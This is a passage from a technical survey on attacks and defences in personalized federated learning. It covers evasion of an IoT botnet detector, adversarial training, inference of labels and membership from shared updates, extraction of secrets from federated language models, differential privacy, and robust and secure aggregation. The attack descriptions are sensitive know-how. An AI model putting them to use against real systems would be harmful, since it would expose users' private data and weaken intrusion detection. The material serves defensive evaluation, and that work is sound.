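Attacks can still transfer between clients with very different data, and the bound does not rule this out. The bound also assumes that each class looks the same on every client, so a camera and a thermostat with equal shares of botnet traffic would count as identical, even though their ordinary traffic differs.

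In experiments on two image datasets, the rank correlation between the difference in class mix and the gap in loss was above 0.4 on one and above 0.5 on the other. This moderate correlation can help testers decide which victims to test first. But differences in class mix did not protect clients, as accuracy on altered images without a defence was below 1% in every setting, including those with uneven data. FedProx personalizes only slightly, so this result is weak evidence about Ditto with a low λ.

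### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training. Each client alters some of its own records to fool its current model, keeps the correct labels, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Kim and colleagues combined it with FedEM and called the combination pFedDef. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, clients altered half of their records.

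| Training, with altered records | Ordinary inputs | Altered by a participant | Altered by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common model | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| FedEM (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| Separate | 30% | 28% | 28% |

The best defense depends on the attacker. Adversarial training of a common model worked better against outsiders and was more accurate on ordinary inputs, but pFedDef was 18 points better against participants. The paper's abstract calls this a "60%" improvement, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeats the figure without explaining that it is relative. Even with pFedDef, victims misclassified more than half of the altered images, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 27 points below that of the undefended common model.

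Uneven data weakens the defence. The next table shows Xiong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, an image network, against one standard attack. Their own method combines adversarial training with a learned filter that splits each image into components and reduces those that attacks exploit.

| Data and defence | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Even, adversarial training | 93.5% | 84.2% |
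| Even, with filter | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Uneven, adversarial training | 86.1% | 49.0% |
| Uneven, with filter | 83.6% | 53.6% |

The filter gained 4.6 points on uneven data, but uneven data lowered adversarial training's score by 35 points. A result on evenly divided data therefore greatly overstates the protection a personalized system would get. Xiong and colleagues also warn that adversarial training works only against the kinds of attack included in the training.

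Kim and colleagues point out that pFedDef may also stop poisoning defences from filtering out hostile updates, because the server combines several models at once. Without a filter, a hostile client could ruin training by sending very large updates. In their test, adversarial training reduced the damage when 10 of 40 clients trained on scrambled labels, but that attack is much milder than sending very large updates.

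### The cost on small devices

Finding an alteration takes several steps, each about as much work as one training step on the same record. A client that alters half of its records in ten steps each, and then trains once on all of them, does 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6 times the usual work. Kim and colleagues found little benefit in altering more than 30% of the records or using more than five steps, and at those settings the client does 2.5 times the usual work. If the client reuses the same altered records for ten rounds, with one pass through the data per round, the average falls to 1.15 times the usual work, although every tenth round still takes 2.5 times as long. Reusing the altered records for too many rounds made the models less resistant.

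FedEM adds its own cost because each client trains and exchanges three models instead of one, which leaves the work to gateways.

pFedDef lets stronger clients alter more records to make up for weaker ones with similar data. There is a limit to this. If the goal is to alter half of all records and a capable client can alter at most 70% of its own, at least 72 of 100 equally large clients must be capable. The scheme also relies on the stronger clients to do what they promise, which a compromised gateway might not.

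In *Sylva* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), clients adapt a large pre-trained model by training small add-on matrices and upload only those, which reduces communication by up to 50 times. The method suits phones better than sensors because each client still has to hold the large model and search for alterations.

### What an attacker can change in network traffic

Malware can change the botnet detector's 115 inputs only through the packets it sends, so it cannot set them one by one as an attacker can set the pixels of an image.

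Suppose malware sends 100 packets of 60 bytes each, so the average size is 60 bytes and the standard deviation is 0. A search on the detector's inputs might find that an average of 300 bytes would pass if nothing else changed. The malware could raise the average to 300 by adding 25 harmless packets of 1,260 bytes, but this would also raise the number of packets to 125 and the standard deviation to 480, and the detector may react to both.

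| Change | Possible for malware? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Send packets more slowly | Yes | The attack takes longer or does less damage |
| Make packets longer | Only if the receiver tolerates the padding | Total traffic rises |
| Add harmless packets | Yes | Packet counts and variation change |
| Make packets shorter than their necessary content | No | – |
| Suppress the device's own traffic | Only by disrupting the device | The owner may notice |
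| Remove earlier packets from a running average | No | The malware has to wait |

A limit on the size of δ is therefore the wrong limit for traffic. A tiny change to the 115 numbers may be impossible, while a large one may cost the malware nothing. A realistic test searches over packet sequences $a$, recalculates the inputs $\phi(a)$, and requires that

$$f_v(\phi(a)) = \text{ordinary} \quad\text{and}\quad U(a)\ge u,$$

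where $U(a)$ measures what the malware achieves, such as the volume of a flood, and $u$ is the least that would still be worthwhile to the attacker. If malware can pass only by cutting its flood to 2% of the original volume, the detector has largely done its job even though it raised no alarm.

Physical sensors also limit what an attacker can do. Someone outside a factory can warm a temperature sensor but cannot easily change the pressure reading at will at the same time. A pattern on a road sign has to fool a car's camera from many distances and in different light. An intruder who already controls the victim's device can write any value into its software, but has no need for evasion.

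### Running the test

The operator trains the system with honest clients only and picks one client as the attacker. The operator should first run that client's unaltered records through the victims' models. Li, Gao and Wang count only records that both the attacker's and the victim's models classify correctly before alteration and that fool the attacker's model afterward. The transfer rate is the share of these records that also fool the victim's model. This avoids counting errors that the victim's model would have made anyway.

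The same search should then run on four models:

- a substitute that the attacker trains on its own records alone
- the attacker's personalized model
- the latest common model or shared part that the attacker received, with its own private layers added where necessary
- the victim's own model, as an upper limit

Under Ditto, the attacker holds both a personalized model and the common one, and attacks built on the common model may transfer better to devices unlike the attacker's. The operator should report results for each pair of device types in both directions, since an attack from a thermostat may work on cameras even if the reverse does not. Further runs should use several cooperating clients and models a few months old. The runs with honest clients also provide the missing baseline for Bad-PFL, the backdoor from Fan and colleagues whose trigger resembles an evasion attack.

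The difference in transfer rate between the substitute and the received models shows how much the attacker gains by taking part. If the substitute reaches 60% and the received models reach 65%, hiding the models or personalizing more would achieve little, and the operator should focus on adversarial training instead. If the rates are 10% and 90%, it is worth protecting the model in the device's hardware and testing a lower λ, as long as the devices still learn enough from one another to recognize new botnets.

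## Finding out what shared updates reveal about a client's data

Updates depend on the records that produced them, so anyone who receives an update or a model can try to work backwards to the data.

### Membership, labels and reconstruction

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a client trained on it. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they trained on than on similar new ones, and the attacker looks for that difference. Label inference aims to find which classes a client's records belong to, or how many records the client has in each class. Reconstruction, also called gradient inversion, aims to recover the records themselves. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) describes one approach in which the attacker starts with random data, computes the update it would cause, and adjusts the data until the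 computed update matches the real one.

| Attack | Curious server | Curious client | Hostile client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Yes, on each client's update | Yes, on the common model, usually without learning which client held the record | Can also poison training to make members easier to detect |
| Label inference | Yes, most easily from the classifier's update | At most totals for all clients in a round | At most totals, as for a curious client |
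| Reconstruction | Yes, best with few records and one training step | Weak on averaged updates, stronger on language models | Stronger still on language models |

Curious clients are weaker attackers because they receive only averages. According to the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), their reconstructions get much worse as the number of clients and the batch size grow. But a client that keeps successive versions of the common model can sometimes tell when records with a certain property first appeared. For the botnet detector, this could reveal the week a new botnet reached one of the households. A hostile client can also insert crafted records and watch how the model's loss changes, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* explains.

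A dishonest server can do more than a curious one because it can alter the model before sending it out. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) cites a proof that such a server can use a fully connected layer to infer without error whether a particular record is in a client's data, if that data is unprotected. Lyu and colleagues' botnet detector consists entirely of fully connected layers.

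### Reading label counts from a classifier

Suppose a client takes one training step on $n$ records. The detector's last layer has a bias for each class, a number that it adds to that class's score. Let $p_i$ be the probability of "botnet" that the detector gives to record $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for botnet records and 0 for ordinary ones. The slope of the loss with respect to the botnet bias is

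$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i) = \bar p - s,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability and $s$ is the share of botnet records.

An untrained detector might give every record a probability of 0.5. If seven of ten records are botnet traffic, the slope is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bias rises by 0.02. The server has the learning rate, so it can recover the slope and calculate that $s$ is 0.7. The client also reports $n$ for the weighted average, so the server can calculate the exact number of botnet records.

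The calculation becomes less reliable as the detector improves. Suppose the server assumes the detector gives botnet records a probability of 0.9 and ordinary records 0.1. If the client's botnet records are harder than usual to detect and get only 0.85, the server estimates nearly nine botnet records instead of the actual seven.

*Federated Art Chase* tested this kind of leak with ten classes of sketches. Its client trained only the last layer, which has 1.3% of the network's parameters, for one step on five sketches from different classes. Choosing the five classes with the lowest bias slopes identified four of the five labels, whereas random guessing would identify 2.5 on average. A search through all 252 possible sets identified all five, but only when the setting used to combine two kinds of evidence was within a narrow range.

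The same update revealed little about the drawings. The server's reconstructions were standard examples of each class. One private "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, but the reconstruction was a complete triangle. The reconstructions had higher pixel error than a blank canvas. Giving the attack the true labels did not improve them, so they were poor because the last layer's update contained little information about the images.

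Averaging several clients' updates hid how common the classes in their data were, but still revealed which classes were missing. The attack accounted for 87.5% of the labels with one client but only 75% with five or ten, which is worse than the 80% it would have scored by assuming that all ten classes were equally common. With two or more clients, it still correctly assigned no records to the two classes that no client had.

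These calculations depend on a single plain training step, but real clients usually take many. Extra steps make the data harder to recover, though *NL-SME* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing data from multi-step updates. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks on large batches, attacks on text, and attacks that exploit leaks accumulated over many rounds.

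### What private layers hide

Under Ditto and FedBN, clients still upload a classifier, so a curious server can apply the label calculation above to their updates. FedRep prevents this calculation because clients keep the classifier on the device.

In *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021) gave early evidence that private layers help protect privacy. They trained networks to recognize activities such as walking and jogging from phone motion sensors, using one dataset of 24 people and another of 58. Clients shared the first two layers and kept the rest private.

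When clients shared the whole network, the server inferred gender with about 90% accuracy on the smaller dataset. Keeping some layers private reduced the server's accuracy in inferring gender and whether a person was overweight by 10 to 20%. It also lowered the accuracy of membership inference on the smaller dataset to close to 50%, the level of guessing, and slightly improved activity recognition.

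Updates still leaked considerable information when some layers were kept private. Even if the accuracy of gender inference fell by 20 points, it would be about 70%. The membership test checked whether a person had taken part in an earlier phase of training, not whether a client had used a particular record. The attack used a general-purpose classifier on the uploaded parameters and did not try to compensate for the missing layers.

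*Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on systems where clients keep their classifiers private. The server runs its own records through the front layers that a FedRep client uploads, and trains an attack model to predict labels from their outputs. It also compares the outputs before and after the client's local training, because the difference reflects the client's data. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, the attack predicted 79.11% of labels correctly for one of the two clients tested and 67.86% for the other. Two older attacks scored between 27% and 40%.

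The server needed a lot of information to do this. It had 500 labelled records, 150 of them from the target client, and it already had the contents of the records whose labels it predicted. It could also have trained an ordinary classifier on those 500 records using the common front layers. The comparison doesn't include such a classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 79.11% came from the client's update. More uneven data did not consistently make the attack more successful, since success against the second client was higher at α = 0.5 (77.15%) than at α = 0.1, where the data was more uneven.

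FedRep therefore stops a server from reading label counts directly from shared updates, but it may not stop a server that already has labelled data from the same household.

### Small groups and rare data

A single record has more influence on a model trained on few records. Suppose ten thermostat records average 2 kilobytes per second. Adding an unusual record of 13 raises the average to 3, while adding it to 1,000 such records would raise the average only to 2.01. Adding a typical record of 2.1 to the original ten would change the average by less than 0.01. Clients with rare data in small groups therefore face the highest risk of membership inference.

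*Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm* (Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi, 2025) measured this effect in the clustering method of Ghosh and colleagues. The researchers divided rotated images of handwritten digits among 200 clients in two groups. When the smaller group had 10% of the clients, membership inference was 81% accurate on its model and 51.5% accurate on the larger group's. Accuracy on the smaller group's model fell to 63% when that group had 30% of the clients, and to 52% when the groups were equal in size.

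Training on large amounts of data can make the risk small. *HE-OFT* (2026) reports that when the final layer was trained on thousands of examples per class, membership inference was close to random guessing, even if the attacker could read that layer.

To reduce the risk in small groups, Jung and colleagues propose IFCA-MIR. The server attacks each group's model and publishes the attack's accuracy with the model. Each client then chooses a group by weighing this risk against the model's loss on the client's own data. In the experiments, each client had a limit on attack accuracy between 50% and 80%, and counted as exposed if the attack on its group's model exceeded that limit. IFCA-MIR cut the number of exposed clients by a factor of up to 5.6.

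However, the attack's accuracy against the small group's model rose from 76.1% to 79.1% on the digits. The privacy improvement came from clients that moved to the larger group. Average model accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points across three datasets. A thermostat that switches groups for privacy might have to accept a model trained mainly for cameras, and its departure would leave even less data in the thermostat group. The method also requires clients to trust the server that carries out the attacks.

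Random selection makes the groups even smaller. If ten of 100 clients are thermostats and the server selects ten clients per round, 41% of rounds include exactly one thermostat. In those rounds, the change in the thermostats' model equals that client's update, so encryption that reveals only each group's sum does not hide it. The server could prevent this by updating a group's model only when several of the group's clients take part.

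### Reading other clients' data as a participant

*Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a participant can extract from other clients without the server's help. Such language models could, for example, learn from many users' messages to complete emails.

The attacker saves the shared model each time it takes part in training, because models from intermediate rounds can leak more than the final one. A secret such as a card number is easiest to extract soon after its owner trains, and later training gradually weakens the model's memory of it. The attacker looks for saved models whose last layers changed in a way typical of unusual text, and exaggerates those changes. It then enters words that often come before a secret, such as "Your verification code is", and lets the model complete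 the text.

This version recovered up to 63% of the secrets without interfering with training, so even a curious client could use it. A hostile client that also mixed the exaggerated changes into its updates recovered up to 71%. The attack also increased the recall of membership inference by 29%. An attempt counted as successful if any of the model's three best guesses contained the secret.

These rates do not apply to the botnet detector because it outputs a class and cannot reproduce a record. Even so, older versions of its common model could plausibly reveal more than the final one, and unusual records could plausibly be the most exposed.

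### Limiting leaks with noise

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what a client sends. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity*, use the standard definition. A randomized training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

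$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a small probability of failure. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who is initially 50% certain that a client used a record can become at most about 73% certain. At ε = 5, the limit is over 99%.

To achieve this, the client computes a gradient $g_i$ for each record in a batch $B$ and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $R$. It then adds random noise to the sum before averaging:

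$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left[\sum_{i\in B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{R}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2R^2 I)\right].$$

The number σ sets the amount of noise. Each training step reveals a little more about the client's data, so four times as many steps require about twice as much noise for the same ε.

Systems with private layers often add noise only to the shared part of the model. The intended privacy guarantee covers what the server receives and anything it computes from that. It does not cover the private part, which trains without noise, or the personalized model's outputs.

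Wang, Jia and colleagues tested two attackers on photographs of pets. The first saw only the updates and did no better than guessing when noise was added. The second could also query the final personalized model and, without noise, ranked a random member above a random non-member 94.7% of the time. With noise at ε between 0.25 and 1, this fell to 55–58%, where 50% is guessing. Adding noise to the shared part therefore also reduced leaks through the personalized model, even though the privacy guarantee doesn't cover those leaks.

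The 94.7% may overstate how well the attacker detected individual training records. The non-members came from other clients, which had photographs of different breeds. An attacker could score well just by recognizing which breeds the client's model was trained on.

The privacy guarantee for the updates also has a gap. The proof assumes that removing one record affects only that record's clipped gradient. But the private part of the model has trained on the same records without noise, so removing one also changes the private part, and through it the other records' gradients. The noise may then be too small for the stated ε. A client can avoid this by clipping its whole update and adding noise in proportion to the clipping limit, which holds whatever the private part has learned.

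A privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's data protects people better than one that covers only single records. A wristband may train on 1,000 records of the same person walking, and hiding the effect of any one record still leaves that person's gait in the update. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022) analyses the broader guarantee. In the paper's theory, only the common model causes privacy loss, and combining it with local training improves the balance between accuracy and privacy.

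The accuracy lost to differential privacy depends partly on how many parameters the clients share. A shortened gradient has a length of at most $R$, but the noise added to $d$ shared parameters has a typical length of $\sigma R\sqrt d$. Wang, Jia and colleagues reduced the shared part of their model from 8,192 numbers to 1,024, which reduces the length of the noise by a factor of about 2.8. Keeping more layers private can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy as well as hide those layers.

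Even so, noise can reduce accuracy considerably. In Jourdan and colleagues' motion-sensor experiments, noise lowered activity recognition accuracy by 10% on one dataset and 6% on the other, and protected users less than private layers did. They added a fixed amount of noise without calculating an ε, so the experiments don't show how private layers compare with noise that provides a formal privacy guarantee.

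In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, noise cut FedRep's accuracy at α = 0.1 from 87.76% to 72.23%, but label inference fell only from 67.86% to 62.11%. They call the noise level ε, but their run without noise has ε = 0, which would normally mean perfect privacy. The values probably describe the amount of noise and are not comparable with ε in other studies. Differential privacy is poorly suited to stopping this attack because it hides whether any single record is present, while the attack uses patterns across many records.

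Adding noise to updates harms the models of small groups most. Averaging the updates of $n$ clients divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so if all clients take part and add equal noise, the model for a group of 10 thermostats has three times as much noise as the model for a group of 90 cameras.

### Consequences for wearables and home sensors

For wristband data, who a record came from may matter more than whether it was used in training. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave a curious server some records from a target user and some from other people. The server ran them through the model uploaded by the target's device and learned how the model's confidence differed between the two groups. It could then identify further records from the target with up to 92% accuracy.

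The attack works because people move differently, and a model trained on one person usually makes more confident predictions about that person's movements. A server could use the attack to link a supposedly anonymous health record to the person wearing the device. The attack needs a complete model with a classifier, so FedRep would block this version, but Ditto would not.

Labels from a home can themselves be sensitive. If the botnet detector uploads its classifier, the server could use label counts to tell which households have had infected devices. An intruder on the server could use the counts to find homes with vulnerable equipment. Label counts from an occupancy sensor could reveal how often nobody is at home. A gateway makes it harder to tell which device produced a record, but its update still describes a single household.

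Before launch, an operator can test for these leaks with volunteers' data:

1. Give the attacker exactly what the real server or client would receive, including successive models and updates from rounds in which a group has only one participant.
2. Test membership with used and unused records from the same person and period, so that the attack cannot succeed just by recognizing the person.
3. Test separately whether the attacker can tell one person's records from another's.
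4. If an app or the server can query the personalized model, repeat both tests with that access.
5. Report results for the most exposed clients and the smallest groups as well as the average.

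## Choosing how the server filters updates

A server can reject suspicious updates or reduce their weight before they reach the shared model. It usually has to inspect each client's update to do this, and a curious operator can use the same access to infer labels or identify people. The choice of filter therefore depends on whom the clients trust as well as on the attacks the operator expects.

Plain averaging offers no protection against malicious clients. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single client can set any weighted average to any value. If five honest clients send updates that add up to 7.2, a sixth client can bring the average to zero by sending −7.2. The attacker has to know the other updates to hit a value exactly, but can do damage without knowing them by sending a very large update.

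### The main rules

Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length, as differentially private training does with gradients. The shortened update keeps its direction, but no client can dominate through size alone. Clipping does not change a hostile update that is below the limit.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. Different clients can supply the median for different parameters, so the result may not resemble any one client's update. To compute the trimmed mean, the server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

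Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, judges whole updates. If the server receives $n$ updates and expects at most $f$ hostile ones, it gives update $i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to it. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, often $n-f$ of them.

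In *FLAME* (2021), the server clusters the clients' models by the angles between them and accepts only the main cluster. It clips the accepted updates to the median update length. Then it adds random noise to the new common model, in proportion to that length, to weaken any backdoor that remains.

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, and trains on it to compute its own update. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, or zero if that similarity is negative. The server then rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

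| Rule | Main assumption | Server's work for $n$ updates of $d$ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Harmful updates are large | About $nd$ |
| Median, trimmed mean | Honest values are close together and outnumber hostile ones | About $nd\log n$ |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | Honest updates are close together, and the server knows a limit on $f$ | About $n^2d$ |
| FLAME | Honest models form the main cluster | About $n^2d$ |
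| FLTrust | The root dataset resembles the clients' data | About $nd$, plus training on the root dataset |

These rules require no extra uploads or work on the devices. The added load on the server is small for the botnet detector. With ten clients and a network of 1.66 million parameters, Krum compares 45 pairs of updates, or about 75 million pairs of numbers. With 1,000 clients per round, it would compare about 830 billion pairs of numbers, and the server would need 6.7 gigabytes to hold all the updates. If the limit is fixed in advance, clipping needs much less memory because the server can add each update to a running total as it arrives.

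### A worked example

Suppose the model has one parameter and six clients take part in a round. Four honest cameras send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. An honest but unusual sensor sends 3.0, and an attacker sends 1.4. The five honest updates average 1.44.

The server is configured for one attacker, so Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The attacker's nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, which gives a score of 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29. The sensor's are 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 away, which gives 9.41. The cameras score between 0.06 and 0.14. If Multi-Krum keeps the five updates with the lowest scores, it therefore drops the sensor's update and keeps the attacker's.

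The next table compares this case with a crude attack in which the attacker sends 100. It assumes that FLTrust's root dataset comes from cameras and gives a server update of 1.0. With only one parameter, the angles between these updates don't distinguish them, so FLAME only clips them and FLTrust only rescales them.

| Rule | Attacker sends 1.4 | Attacker sends 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.43 | 17.87 |
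| Clipping at 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | 1.12 | 1.44 |
| FLAME, before noise | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| FLTrust | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multi-Krum works perfectly against the crude attack. Plain averaging comes closest to the honest average under the subtle attack, because every filter drops the sensor or reduces its influence.

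An attacker who knows the rule can do more damage by sending an update that scores lower than the sensor's. If the attacker sends −0.8, Krum gives that update a score of 9.74 and the sensor's 10.85, so Multi-Krum again drops the sensor's update. The result falls to 0.68, less than half the honest average. If a fifth camera had taken the sensor's place, Multi-Krum would have dropped the attacker's update instead.

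### Why uneven data weakens outlier removal

Krum's original proof assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution, that they vary little compared with their average, and that $2f+2<n$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of attackers. With six clients, one of them an attacker, the variation must stay below about 24% of the average. The cameras' updates vary by 11%, but adding the sensor raises this to 55%, so the proof no longer applies.

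Random client selection can violate the other condition. With ten clients per round, the proof applies only if at most three are hostile. If 20 of the 100 clients are hostile, the server selects more than three of them in about one round in nine.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They measure each rule by κ, the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them attackers, no rule can achieve a κ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for ten clients and one attacker. For the same setup, κ is between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum keeping nine updates, and between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum. An earlier analysis, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), had put the upper limit for Krum at 6.75.

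These guarantees weaken as honest clients differ more. In the worked example, the sensor increases the honest variance from 0.0125 to 0.618, so for the same κ the guarantee allows about 50 times as much squared error. The number of attackers also limits how small κ can be. With four hostile clients among ten, no rule can achieve a κ below 2.

The proof of Multi-Krum's lower bound uses nearly the same situation as the worked example. A few honest updates lie on one side of the majority, and the same number of hostile updates lie slightly closer to it on the other side, so Multi-Krum drops the honest minority and keeps the hostile updates.

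The server can filter out a rare device's updates in every round. The device still receives the common model, but its data never affects that model, so it may do better by training alone.

Comparing updates among devices of the same type helps the server filter out an attacker's update. If the attacker in the example controls a camera, the server can compare that camera's update of 1.4 with those of the four honest cameras. Krum then gives the attacker's update the highest score, and Multi-Krum, set to keep four updates, drops it. But the sensor is the only one of its type, so the server would have to accept its update unfiltered or train without it. This approach also fails if a single flaw lets the attacker take over most of the cameras.

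Trusted data can help when attackers are in the majority, provided it covers every type of device. In the traffic-level example, the cameras send +4 and the thermostat sends −4. FLTrust would ignore the thermostat if its trusted root dataset came entirely or mostly from cameras. To avoid this, the operator would need separate root data and a separate comparison for each device type.

*Federated Art Chase* tested FLTrust with a root dataset of 1,000 sketches. When 30% of clients were hostile, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%. With 50% hostile, the rate fell from 31.3% to 4.0%, and accuracy on ordinary sketches did not measurably change. When all clients were hostile, FLTrust offered no protection.

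The test conditions favoured FLTrust because the root dataset came from the same collection as the clients' sketches, and the attackers only poisoned their own data. PFedBA, a backdoor attack designed for personalized systems, worked on the botnet data even with FLTrust in place.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update with random masks that cancel out when the updates are added, so the server sees only the sum. In the common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

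Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 6. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 30.

- A sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71.
- B sends 2 − 50 + 30 = −18.
- C sends 6 − 20 − 30 = −44.

The sum is 9, as it would be without the masks. Real systems use masks so large and random that a single masked update reveals nothing. If a client drops out partway through, its partners' masks no longer cancel, so clients also share backup information that lets the server remove the leftover masks. When every client pairs with every other, 100 clients need 4,950 agreements and 1,000 clients need 499,500.

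The masks also prevent the server from filtering updates, because it cannot compute a median, a distance or a cosine similarity from the number 9. The server can ask clients to clip their own updates, but it cannot check whether a hostile client has done so.

As a compromise, an operator can run secure aggregation in small groups and filter the groups' sums, which are all the server sees. With groups of ten, if 1% of clients are hostile, about 10% of the groups contain at least one hostile client, and a median of the sums can still work. If 10% are hostile, about 65% of the groups contain at least one, and the honest sums are in the minority.

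Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compare, only IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and a robust rule, and the two features may not work together. Alibaba's FedScope lists Ditto, Krum and a related filter called Bulyan, but not secure aggregation. Secure hardware could filter updates without letting the server's operator read them, but only Huawei's MindSpore lists such hardware.

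### Filtering hidden updates

Several designs try to combine filtering with privacy. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds Multi-Krum into a secure aggregation protocol and requires more than $2A+2$ clients to tolerate $A$ hostile ones. Hiding the updates does not change which ones Multi-Krum selects, so an honest device with unusual updates faces the same disadvantage.

DP2Guard, the industrial scheme from Han and colleagues, needs no agreements between clients because each device sends one masked share of its update to each of two servers. The first server subtracts the average share from each share it holds and sends the results to the second server. The second server does the same subtraction with its own shares, then adds the two sets of results. This cancels the masks and gives the second server the difference between each client's update and the average.

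To find attackers, the second server measures how strongly each update follows the main direction of variation and how similar it is to the other updates. It divides the clients into two clusters and, if these are far enough apart, rejects the smaller one. The server also keeps a trust score for each client, which gives past behaviour 70% of the weight.

The trust score can favour an attacker who behaves well at first. In the published equations, the final average includes every client, weighted by its trust score. A fully trusted client that turns hostile would keep a score of at least 0.7 in the first round of its attack. But the text describes rejected clients as excluded from the average, so an operator would have to check which version the software uses.

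There is a more serious problem with the privacy claim. Let $g_i$ be client $i$'s update, $\bar g$ the plain average and $\tau_i$ the client's trust weight. The second server knows every difference $g_i-\bar g$ and every weight. The scheme then publishes the weighted total $\sum_i\tau_i g_i$. Because the weights add up to one, the second server can calculate

$$\bar g=\sum_i\tau_i g_i-\sum_i\tau_i(g_i-\bar g),$$

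and adding $\bar g$ to each difference gives every client's exact update. It can do this without any help from the first server. Han and colleagues present a proof that neither server learns the updates, but the scheme's own equations contradict it. An operator should therefore treat the second server as able to read every update.

DP2Guard's filter did well in tests with 50 clients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 under the strongest of four attacks.

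| Rule | 10% hostile | 40% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 58.1% | 24.3% |
| FLTrust | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| DP2Guard | 67.4% | 64.5% |

DP2Guard outperforms FLTrust by only a small margin, but unlike FLTrust, it does not need clean data on the server. The exact figures may be unreliable because Multi-Krum's scores are identical, to the last decimal, against two different attacks with 20%, 30% and 40% hostile clients, on both even and uneven data.

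Each device does little extra computation, since it only generates random numbers and adds them. It uploads two shares instead of one update, so a 6.7-megabyte model requires uploading about 13.3 megabytes. Alternatives based on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, demand more of the device because it has to encrypt every parameter and send much larger files.

### Recent schemes for personalized and IoT systems

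*PFedRobust* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares classes instead of clients. Each client divides its data by class and trains a small yes-or-no classifier for each one. For each class, the server computes what a poisoned common model would look like and rejects classifiers too similar to it. It measures similarity with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another.

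The scheme can remove the effect of differences in class mix between clients. If a camera has mostly ordinary traffic and a thermostat mostly botnet traffic, the server no longer compares two models trained on different mixes. But the scheme assumes that records of the same class are alike on all clients. Ordinary traffic differs between a camera and a thermostat, so their classifiers for that class may differ even when both devices are honest.

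PFedRobust targets data poisoning, and stopping that would not show that it can stop an attacker who writes arbitrary updates. It also multiplies the number of models, so the botnet detector would need up to 11 classifiers per device. Which classifiers a device uploads could reveal the kinds of traffic it has recorded.

In RIFLE, from Arefijamal and colleagues, clients send predictions instead of model updates. The server gives all clients the same public dataset, and each client returns its model's scores for those records. The server weights client $i$ in proportion to $1/(1+K_i)$, where $K_i$ is the divergence between the client's predictions and the server's own, so clients that agree with the server get more weight. The server also checks whether a client's predictions drift away from the common model between rounds.

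This prevents a hostile client from writing directly to the common model's parameters, but the weighting still favours typical devices. A client with a divergence of 3 gets a quarter of the weight of a client that agrees perfectly, while an attacker that changes its answers only slightly loses much less weight.

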